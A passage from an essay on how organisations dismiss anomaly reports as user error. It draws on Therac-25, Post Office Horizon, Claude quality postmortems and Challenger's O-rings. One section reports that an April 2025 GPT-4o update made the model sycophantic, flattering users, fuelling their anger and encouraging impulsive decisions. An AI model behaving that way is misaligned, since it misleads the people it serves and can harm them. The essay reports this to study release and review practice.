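The Tyler fault also doesn't fit the usual choice between "system fault" and "user error", because it took both. The operator made a mistake, and her skill at correcting it quickly exposed a bug in the software. The Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had the same bug. It would blow fuses and trip breakers as often as three times a week when new students started using it, and then the problem would stop for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, worked out that beginners edited the settings in unusual ways and that certain sequences triggered the fault. The hardware on that machine stopped the beam, so the bug was only a nuisance. Someone who blamed the blown fuses on the students' mistakes would have been partly right but would have missed the software bug.

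AECL planned changes to the software and hardware after the Tyler accidents, but had not yet installed them when a different bug caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. One of its managers later said that the changes would have prevented the overdose. AECL tested the machine and again found no fault. The hospital's physicist exposed a film with the turntable in the wrong position, and it appeared to match a film that the operator had accidentally left under the patient. The software skipped a position check on every 256th pass through one routine, and the operator had pressed a button at that moment. The burn had the same stripes as one that the hospital had recorded as "cause unknown" a year before.

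AECL repeatedly went from "we can't find a way for this to happen" to "this can't happen", and hospitals relied on that conclusion when they went on treating patients. In AECL's defence, it sent engineers to Hamilton and Tyler, and these machines treated patients safely nearly all the time. The one at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there.

### What happens to bugs that developers can't reproduce

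Software developers regularly face a milder version of the same problem. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) analysed 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and one company. Developers had marked 17% of them as non-reproducible at least once. They later marked only 3% of these as fixed. In a sample of the fixed reports, about two-thirds had needed a code change, which works out to roughly 2% of all the non-reproducible reports.

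This looks like a strong case for closing such reports. Some also take up many people's time. One report about Eclipse, a programming tool, drew 62 comments from 28 people discussing how to reproduce it. If another look costs $2,000 and has a 2% chance of finding a fault, it is worth the money only if missing the fault would cost more than $100,000, and few bugs in a programming tool cost that much.

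But the 2% leaves out a lot of real faults. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 1,643 of the non-reproducible reports to find out why developers couldn't reproduce them:

| Reason | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Another repair had already fixed the problem | 45% |
| The reporter's equipment, settings or other software differed | 24% |
| The report lacked information | 14% |
| The reporter and developers expected different behaviour | 12% |
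| The failure happened only intermittently | 3% |
| Other reasons, including reporters' mistakes | 2% |

So nearly half of these reporters had probably seen a real problem. Plain mistakes by the reporter fell into the smallest category, though the 12% included some misunderstandings. The study excluded reports that developers had rejected as invalid, which presumably contained many more user errors. Still, a failure to reproduce a problem is poor evidence that the user imagined it.

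Developers might also have found more of the faults behind these reports if they had tried harder. At the company, they marked only 4% of reports as non-reproducible and later fixed 17% of those, compared with 1% to 9% in the open-source projects. The paper suggests that the company had more at stake and put more effort into difficult reports, but this is only one company, and it may have had a stricter policy.

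Facebook once closed a report of a real flaw too early. The flaw let anyone post on other users' pages, but Facebook's engineers replied that the report didn't contain enough technical detail for them to act on.

### Who is reporting, and to whom

People who receive a report judge the reporter as well as the report. When decision-makers hear a warning and carry on regardless, researchers who study troubled software projects call it the *deaf effect*. Keil and Robey introduced the term after interviewing auditors whose warnings organisations had ignored.

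Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, tested the idea in a role-playing experiment. People were willing to change course when they saw a warning as relevant, and how relevant it seemed depended on the messenger's credibility and gender. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, describes a later experiment in which 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between putting the system into use and holding it back for more testing. Credibility mattered again, and so did whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project*, likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility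 or whose role didn't include delivering it.

Most people who notice an anomaly in a system were not appointed to comment on it. A bookkeeper who notices one in the accounting software, for example, is employed to keep the books. An organisation could have her report anomalies to someone whom managers already expect to bring bad news, and give that person the job of presenting them.

The relationship between messenger and recipient also seems to matter. In *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) ran two experiments. Recipients who saw the messenger as a partner took a warning more seriously and were less willing to continue the project. These effects were larger when recipients felt they had a lot of control over the project.

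A follow-up, *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, used 78 sets of answers from accounting students in Belgium. The students played the owner of a software project at an insurance company, and an internal auditor advised them to change course. Some read that managers treated the auditor as a "trusted partner", others that he was an "opponent who is not to be trusted". This description accounted for about 16% of the variation in how willing they were to continue. Telling them that the executive board strongly backed its auditors made no difference overall. It seemed to make them less willing to continue when the auditor was described as an opponent, but more willing when he was described as a partner.

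The students were about 23 years old and had almost no work experience. Some received explicit instructions not to trust the man, so it is unsurprising that they followed them. The experiments also varied the messenger's reputation, not the system's, so they don't directly show that people discount warnings about systems they trust.

A receiver can reasonably give less weight to reports from someone who is often wrong, because those reports have a lower likelihood ratio. How pleasant she is to work with is a much weaker guide. An auditor who wants to embarrass project owners might raise more false alarms, but he might also look harder. The receiver could check his past reports to find out which.

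Something similar may happen with real bugs. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the person who reported them had a better reputation, and if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near one another. This could be sensible, since people with good reputations may find more important bugs and describe them better. But an unknown reporter in another building starts at a disadvantage even when she has found something serious, so it would be worth having someone read a sample of reports with the names removed.

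### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the release. Beforehand, the model's automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

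The numbers deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so good scores were weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The user trial was arguably worse. People tend to like flattery, so users would have approved of a sycophantic model at least as often as a sound one, and their approval was no evidence that the model was sound. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. The testers' vague impression was the only evidence in the account that pointed towards the fault.

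A tester's unease isn't always enough reason to stop a release. If testers find every new version slightly off, their unease also has a likelihood ratio of about 1. To judge their unease, OpenAI would need to know how often they had objected to earlier releases and how often they had been right. But it could have delayed the update for a few days, without abandoning it, to ask the testers for examples and build a quick test from them. The delay would have done little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of users to the update.

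OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users opt in to an early trial.

Some later evidence suggests that this helped. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, so by then it was measuring the fault it had missed. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about testers, because a team with a good sycophancy score no longer needs to rely on anyone's impressions. The promise matters most for the next fault that has no test. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, since they wouldn't normally hear about a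 release that testers had stopped. OpenAI could publish, with each model, how many testers objected and what it did in response.

### Rules for triage

Triage is the first sorting of reports into those to investigate, hold or close. The person doing it should record what the reporter saw before anyone decides what caused it, because other evidence may not exist or may be lost during the delay. In Marietta, the feature that printed treatment data was switched off, so there was no paper record of the overdose. In Yakima, staff had thrown away the beam-shaping trays by the time they decided that the woman's reaction was abnormal. For an AI model, the record should include the full conversation, the model version, its settings and any tools it used. Software can save most of this automatically when someone presses a report button. The person doing triage should put their own opinion in a separate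 field, so that the next reader can disagree with it.

"Unlikely" and "closed" should also be different entries. A receiver who doubts a report can mark it as unlikely, note her rough estimate and what would change it, and hold the report. She should close it only when someone has found a cause that explains what the reporter saw, or when the possible harm is too small to justify more work. "Could not reproduce" isn't a cause, so it should lead to a hold, with a note of what investigators tried. Holding a report takes almost no work until somebody has to read it again, and the report is useful if another hospital or customer later describes the same thing. Firefox's developers were harsher with their backlog. An automated message warned that the system would close any report that no second user had confirmed within three months, unless someone updated it in the next two weeks. That is tolerable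 for a browser, but a radiation clinic with the same rule would need a second patient to be affected before it could confirm a report.

Finally, someone other than the system's owner should close reports about it. AECL designed the Therac-25, sold it, investigated the complaints and decided when it had answered them. AECL's engineers were best placed to examine the software, so the owner should still investigate and give an opinion. Someone else should then check whether the explanation covers everything the reporter described. AECL argued in its letter to Yakima that the machine could not have caused the burn, but the hospital still had no explanation for the stripes. A reviewer with no stake in the machine could have refused to close the case for that reason.

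A second reader costs money and will understand the system less well than its owner. For low-risk software, the owner can close reports alone and a colleague can check a sample of them. For software that could seriously hurt people, an engineer from another product team could spend a few hours a week reading the proposed closures, with the right to call the reporter and ask whether the explanation fits what she saw.

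## Combining reports that were each blamed on the user

Someone who marks a doubtful report "unlikely" is probably right about that report. But if eight colleagues each receive a similar report and nobody compares the eight, they can all judge the odds correctly and still miss a real fault.

### How weak reports add up

Suppose staff trust an accounting system so much that they put the odds of a particular fault at 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. A customer then reports that her balance is too low. Such a report is three times as probable if the fault exists as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. It multiplies the odds by 3, and so does each further report, as long as the reports are *independent*, meaning here that nobody complained because somebody else did and the customers didn't all share the same misunderstanding.

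| Reports | Odds of a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 20% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 999 | 87% |

If eight clerks each receive one of these reports, each estimates a 0.3% chance of a fault. In the earlier example, a $2,000 investigation of a possible $100,000 fault was worth paying for only if the chance of a fault was above 2%, so all eight clerks close their reports. A single clerk who received all eight reports would have started investigating at the third. Training the eight clerks to be more open-minded wouldn't help much, because 0.3% is the right estimate for anyone who has seen only one report.

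The table leaves out everyone who didn't complain. A serious fault in a busy system should produce a lot of complaints, and a busy system also gets mistaken complaints every week. The receiver therefore also needs to know how many complaints are normal. Eight complaints mean much more at an office that normally gets one every few months than at a bank that gets hundreds a day.

### An alarm based on counts

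Suppose a help desk normally receives four complaints a week about wrong balances, nearly all of them customers' mistakes. If the complaints are independent, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for such counts, predicts 12 or more by chance in about one week in 1,100, or once in 21 years. The help desk could therefore require someone to look into the complaints whenever a week's total reaches 12, and chance alone would rarely trigger a needless investigation.

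A lower threshold catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms:

| Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Average wait if a fault doubles complaints | Average wait if a fault triples them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a week | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 10 a week | 120 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 12 a week | 1,100 weeks | 8.9 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

If a wrong balance could bankrupt someone, finding the fault seven weeks earlier is worth two or three false alarms a year.

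An alarm doesn't prove that there is a fault. If the suspected fault would triple complaints from four a week to 12, a week with exactly 12 complaints is about 178 times as probable with the fault as without it. That raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 15%, and a second such week raises it to 97%. A week with eight complaints only about doubles the odds, because a fault of that size would usually have produced more. The 87% in the first table is roughly right only where such complaints are rare. If the normal rate were one every ten weeks, eight in a week would raise the chance of a fault to about 84%.

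The formula also slightly underestimates false alarms, because real complaints bunch together at the end of the month or after a holiday. A help desk should therefore check its threshold against its own past counts. An organisation that watched 200 symptoms, each averaging four complaints a week, would get a false alarm every five or six weeks even with the threshold at 12.

A count-based alarm also misses any fault that has been present since the system's first day, because complaints about that fault are already part of the normal four a week.

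### Copying and press coverage

Suppose the first customer posts her complaint online, and seven others who haven't checked their balances repeat it. The eight reports contain only one observation, so the chance of a fault is still 0.3%.

Press coverage does subtler damage. After a newspaper reports that the software loses money, a customer who mistyped a figure is more likely to blame the software. A likelihood ratio of 3 means that a fault adds two genuine reports for every mistaken one. If the coverage doubles the mistaken reports and leaves the genuine ones unchanged, the ratio falls to 2, because there are now four reports with the fault for every two without it. Eight reports then give about a 20% chance of a fault instead of 87%.

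People who have never met can also make the same mistake. If a badly labelled button leads eight customers to enter a payment twice, their reports will match even though the software adds correctly. The help desk can learn from these reports that the label is misleading, but shouldn't conclude from them that the arithmetic is wrong.

But publicity also brings out people who had real trouble and thought they were alone. An organisation that dismissed every complaint made after a news story would lose their reports. It could instead ask each person when the trouble happened, what they noted down at the time, and whether they had already heard of other cases. Complaints that a help desk closed as user error before the story are especially valuable, because the publicity can't have influenced them.

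### Horizon and the people who ran the branches

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most local branches under contract, used it to record sales, pay out benefits and take payments for banks and utility companies.

Fraser (2019), the judge in the later High Court case, explains in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* how a branch balanced its accounts. Every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated what the branch should hold from its opening cash and stock and the transactions recorded since. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall. A theft, a typing error and a software fault that recorded a payment twice would all look the same to her, because each would leave less in the till than the screen showed. A single shortfall was therefore weak evidence of a software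 fault, so the Post Office needed to compare branches.

In 2009 Computer Weekly reported on seven subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office had told each of them that nobody else was having problems, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health*. (The Therac-25's maker gave the hospital in Yakima much the same answer.) Seven cases found by a journalist in a national network prove little about how common the problem was. But a subpostmaster who believed she was the only one had good reason to suspect her staff or herself, and less reason to keep complaining.

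Complaints also had to get past several groups. A subpostmaster could call the Post Office's business support centre or the Horizon helpdesk. Fujitsu had further lines of support behind the helpdesk, and the specialists who could examine the software were in the last one. Subpostmasters commonly complained that the helpdesk didn't help them investigate shortfalls. Rod Ismay, the Post Office's former head of product and branch accounting, told the public inquiry that when nobody could find an error to explain a loss, the Post Office assumed the subpostmaster had caused it, by theft or by mistake.

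Such a rule depends on a thorough search, and the search could be shallow. In his earlier role as head of risk and control, Ismay investigated alleged computer problems at branches by asking the IT department and Fujitsu whether the allegations had any basis. Fujitsu also had a scale of charges for audit data requests, and the parties disputed before Fraser whether those charges had discouraged the Post Office from making them.

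The rule also made the record unreliable. More than 700 subpostmasters and branch workers faced prosecution between 1999 and 2014, nearly one a week. An accounting system that seems to catch a thief every week looks valuable, but if some of those thefts never happened, its faults are improving its reputation. To notice this, someone would have had to ask whether prosecutions had risen when Horizon was introduced, and whether so many people with clean records had really started stealing.

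An alarm based on complaint counts might well have failed with Horizon. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office installed the system, so there was no quiet period to compare later counts with. The Post Office could still have compared branches with one another, compared the new system with the old one, or reopened a sample of closed complaints.

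### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, concluded in his first volume that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. He was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. For practical purposes, though, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Horizon Online replaced the original system in 2010 and had faults of the same kind.

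By then people were publicly questioning the software, and the Post Office's managing director, David Smith, asked Ismay for a report. Ismay had no written terms of reference. He understood the request as "Please can you list out the reasons for assurance?" and supplied those reasons. He told the inquiry that he had presented one side of the issue, as asked.

A report written to those instructions would have been favourable whether the system was sound or not, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. Anyone at the Post Office who became more confident in Horizon after reading it was making a mistake, even if every sentence in it was true.

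Ismay's defence was that several people had told him the system was reliable. He had asked Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, and the Post Office's own IT team. But reassurances, like complaints, support each other only if they are independent. If the IT team's confidence came from Fujitsu, he had heard Fujitsu's opinion twice. He conceded that he should have described the reassurances as untested assertions, and blamed time pressure and his workload for not doing so.

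The Post Office had considered an outside review and decided against it. It said it believed in Horizon and saw a review mainly as a way to give others the same confidence. It expected that people would "still ask 'what if'" whatever the reviewers concluded, and that defence lawyers would raise questions the report didn't answer. It also said that the accountants Ernst & Young and Deloitte would both attach significant caveats and could give only limited support in court.

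Most reviews of a large system end in caveats, and a court needed to hear the ones about Horizon. If two large accounting firms wouldn't vouch for the system without reservations, the Post Office had no basis for presenting its data as wholly reliable when it prosecuted people. A general audit would have been expensive and couldn't have shown that the software worked correctly at a particular branch on a particular day, but Ismay eventually agreed that the Post Office should have commissioned an independent report.

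Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office brought in outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. They found major problems with the software and the processes around it, and Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office sacked them when they began to uncover the truth.

### How the subpostmasters combined their own reports

The subpostmasters finally combined the complaints themselves. In 2009 some of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and by 2017 a court had allowed about 555 claimants to sue as a group.

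The Post Office argued in court that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls, which it blamed on subpostmasters' carelessness, fault or crime. The claimants argued that both the original system and Horizon Online were unreliable and had produced discrepancies that the Post Office unfairly blamed on them. In December 2019 the judge, Fraser, found for the claimants. The Post Office had already agreed that month to settle for £57.75 million. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), summarise the result in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* as a finding of numerous issues with Horizon. The inquiry says that Fraser's two substantive judgments accepted the claimants' main contentions without reservation.

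The 555 claims were not independent reports. By then the claimants shared a campaign, lawyers and a decade of press coverage, and some would have joined because others had. But the court didn't have to rely on the number. It heard technical experts from both sides and examined bugs individually, with a list of them in an appendix to the judgment. Any organisation should likewise treat a count of reports as a reason to examine the software, and decide the question on what the examination finds.

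The inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. Some had gone to prison or become bankrupt, and the inquiry heard that despair had driven some to suicide. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation schemes by the summer of 2025.

Volume 1, published in July 2025, mainly covers this harm and the payments for it. It leaves the detailed evidence on who knew what to later volumes, none of which appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October, tracks the recommendations made so far. Williams initially assumed that the present version of Horizon, in use since 2017, is much more robust, but he has warned that this assumption may not be wholly justified.

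### Honest disbelief and concealment

A helpdesk worker who told a subpostmaster that nobody else had this problem may have believed it. If she could see only her own calls, she may have known of no other cases. If her manager had heard of other cases and let her go on saying it, the manager was hiding them. The subpostmaster could not tell from her statement alone which was happening.

The finding that employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" covers both kinds of people, and we can't say how many there were of each until the later volumes appear. There is some evidence of deliberate messaging. Shaun Turner, a former executive at the business support centre, told the inquiry that staff received messages about how robust Horizon was, and that he had the impression they came from the board down. He also described a "general theme" of worry that people would lose confidence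 in the system if they knew about its problems. A manager who sincerely believed in Horizon might have sent the messages about robustness, but the worry is harder to excuse, because people wouldn't have had it unless they thought the system had problems.

A clerk who honestly thinks each caller is the only one will change her mind when she can search other people's calls. But if a manager already knows about the other callers, somebody outside his control needs to be able to see their calls. In January 2019 Computer Weekly reported that the litigation was about to reveal thousands of known errors in Horizon. So staff somewhere had been recording errors, but the people whose accounts were wrong couldn't look them up.

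### The presumption that computers work

The criminal courts might have caught what the Post Office missed, but English law made this difficult. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The wording comes from a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the report's statement that courts will presume "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and notes that the Commission meant this to include computers.

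The law used to put the burden on the other side. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system had been working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Since its repeal, a case like those against the subpostmasters has worked roughly as follows:

1. The prosecution produces a computer record that shows a loss.
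2. The court presumes that the computer was working.
3. The defendant can challenge this, but needs some evidence of a malfunction.
4. If she finds none, the court can treat the loss as real, and the remaining question is who caused it.

The best evidence at step 3 would be other people's reports of the same trouble and the system's error logs. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu held both. The subpostmaster had only her own shortfall, which looked just like theft. Each court therefore judged one weak report at a time, much as the eight clerks did, but a wrong decision could send someone to prison.

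The presumption has a purpose. Courts constantly see computer records, from phone logs to breath tests, and nearly all are correct. The Ministry of Justice has pointed out that requiring prosecutors to prove that any device was working could slow cases down. Defendants could also then demand expensive proof about machines that nobody seriously doubts.

Reform has been slow. Lawyers and computer scientists had prepared recommendations at the ministry's request by December 2020. In January 2025, the UK government called for evidence in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. That call has closed, Keir Starmer's government left office in 2026, and the rule appears not to have changed by early December 2026. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls reform urgent and argues that the Law Commission based the presumption on incorrect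 conclusions. It also cites a bug in the courts service's own software that made evidence disappear or appear to be missing. The bug came to light in August 2025 after a cover-up.

One proposal would have organisations disclose a system's technical standards and performance and review them regularly. Computer Weekly quotes a call to extend such safeguards to civil cases. A narrower rule would take less work and could require the prosecution to disclose every report of the same symptom, including those closed as user error, before a court presumed that the system was working. For a breathalyser, this might take an afternoon. In the Horizon cases, it would have given the first defendants some of the evidence that claimants obtained almost twenty years later.

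### Three faults in Claude at once

AI developers have much better data than the Post Office's helpdesk had, but they can find it just as hard to see a pattern in complaints. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that this initially looked like normal variation. It was really three faults that overlapped, as Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains:

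- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- Also from 25 August, a change in how Claude picks its next word exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

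The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers. The change raised the share to a peak of 16% two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

These figures partly explain why users contradicted one another. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. One person could get poor responses all afternoon while a colleague using the same model saw nothing wrong, and each could doubt the other in good faith. The compiler bug was even more confusing, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come and go depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

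Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets a test question right. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't study the bad answers. There were three faults, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't seem to have one cause.

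Complaints jumped on 29 August, so a count-based alarm would probably have sounded. But nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's change in traffic, because Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. An alarm is much more useful if the person who answers it can see a list of that week's changes.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the corrections by 18 September. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would continuously check quality on the systems customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. Users could follow some of this as it happened on Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), where the company said that it was investigating and later that it had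 found another affected model.

Anthropic's openness about the faults hurt its reputation. In *Anthropic*, a short post about the company's account, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the detail but wrote that the company's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". Such damage gives companies a reason to keep quiet about these faults, although many of Anthropic's users already knew that something was wrong.

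### The same trouble in 2026

Seven months later it happened again, for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes in March and April 2026. This time the models and the servers behind them were working normally.

| Started | What had changed | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code put less effort into reasoning by default | It seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
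| 26 March | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of its answers | Worse code | 20 April |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Some staff were using different versions from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from the engineers looking for it. That bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. After the investigation began, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

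The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop. Few users could have demonstrated a drop that small on their own, but thousands together might have.

The improvements promised in 2025 evidently didn't prevent this, but that doesn't show they were useless, since they mostly concerned servers that worked properly in 2026. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. It credited the solution to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

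Both accounts show that a company can take complaints seriously and still spend weeks unable to tell reports of a fault from the usual complaints. They don't show staff blaming users as the Post Office did. Both are Anthropic's own, and neither gives the number of complaints, so outsiders can't work out how early a count would have revealed each fault.

### Keeping one register

An organisation can avoid much of this by keeping all reports in one register, whether they arrive by phone, e-mail, feedback button or a conversation with an engineer. Reports that staff closed as user error should stay in it. None of the inquiries or accounts above tested such a register, so the rules below are inferences from what went wrong.

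Reports are easier to combine when they are filed by symptom. If one clerk files a shortfall under "theft" and another files one under "training", a search for either word will miss the other report. Both belong under what the clerk saw, such as "cash lower than the screen shows". A short list of standard symptoms makes it possible to count reports, and keeping the reporter's own words helps when the list turns out to be wrong.

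Staff can miss a connection between reports if they group them only by symptom, because one fault can cause several symptoms. The bug that made Claude forgetful probably also led to complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which looked like a separate problem. Staff should therefore also be able to sort reports by date, software version and location, and compare them with a log of recent changes.

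Someone who reports a shortfall should learn how many others have reported a similar one and whether anybody has found the cause. To limit copying, the form can show her the similar reports only after she has sent her own. The organisation will have to remove names and private data from them. If the details would help an attacker, it can show only the number of reports.

A visible register will also help some dishonest people, since a thief could blame a known bug for missing cash. The Post Office would have had reason to worry about this, but an investigator can check whether the bug could have affected the branch on the date of the loss. Hiding the register also leaves honest people without a defence.

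**Complaints should be counted per unit of use.** If four complaints a week are normal and the number of transactions doubles, eight a week become normal. An alarm still set at 12 would then go off by chance about every nine weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. A fall in use is more dangerous because it can hide a rise in the complaint rate. If use halves and complaints stay at four a week, the rate has doubled.

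Rates for the whole system can also hide a fault that affects few people. Suppose 1% of customers use a particular tablet, and a fault on that tablet causes two extra complaints a week. The total rises from four to six, which often happens by chance. Among the tablet users, though, one complaint every 25 weeks is normal, and two in the same week would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 weeks. An organisation that watched 100 such groups would get a false alarm roughly every 13 weeks. When people can go to prison because of an accounting system's records, someone could surely spend a morning investigating each alarm.

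## Keeping repeated anomalies from becoming accepted

A register can show staff that an anomaly keeps coming back, but they may just get used to it. If nothing terrible happens the first few times, the anomaly starts to look like part of how the system works. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

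Vaughan summarises the process in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). It goes roughly like this:

1. The system does something that its design doesn't allow.
2. Engineers analyse the anomaly and calculate that the system could tolerate more of it.
3. They and their managers declare it an acceptable risk and carry on.
4. That decision becomes the baseline for the next one, so only something worse attracts attention.

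"Deviance" here means a departure from expected performance, which can happen even when engineers work carefully and nobody breaks a rule. The warnings are also less clear at the time than they look afterwards. In her NASA chapter, Vaughan points out that the shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they took the pattern as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

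### Four years of damaged O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with putty to keep heat away from them. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces what happened instead.

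The first warning came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, when the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. A Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol didn't think the movement would cause significant problems. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, so a failure of the first ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA headquarters then waived its requirement for a backup. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Some of that reputation came from the Titan III rocket, whose reliable booster was the basis for the shuttle's.

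The rings sealed the field joints between the segments and a joint at the nozzle. Each joint had a primary ring, which was meant to seal it, and a secondary ring as a backup.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system |
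| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, found that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
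| April 1985 | A nozzle's primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and soot past primary rings in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 12 January 1986 | Erosion in field and nozzle joints | The readiness reviews for Challenger did not mention the O-rings |

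Damage also became more common. In the Commission's list of flights, gas or heat had reached the rings in these joints on two of the first eight flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15. Part of the reason was a safety check before launch, in which technicians pumped air into each joint to test for leaks. The air could blow holes in the putty, and these later let hot gas through. NASA raised the test pressure to be sure that the rings, not the putty, were holding the air. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle damage went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted a reliable leak test.

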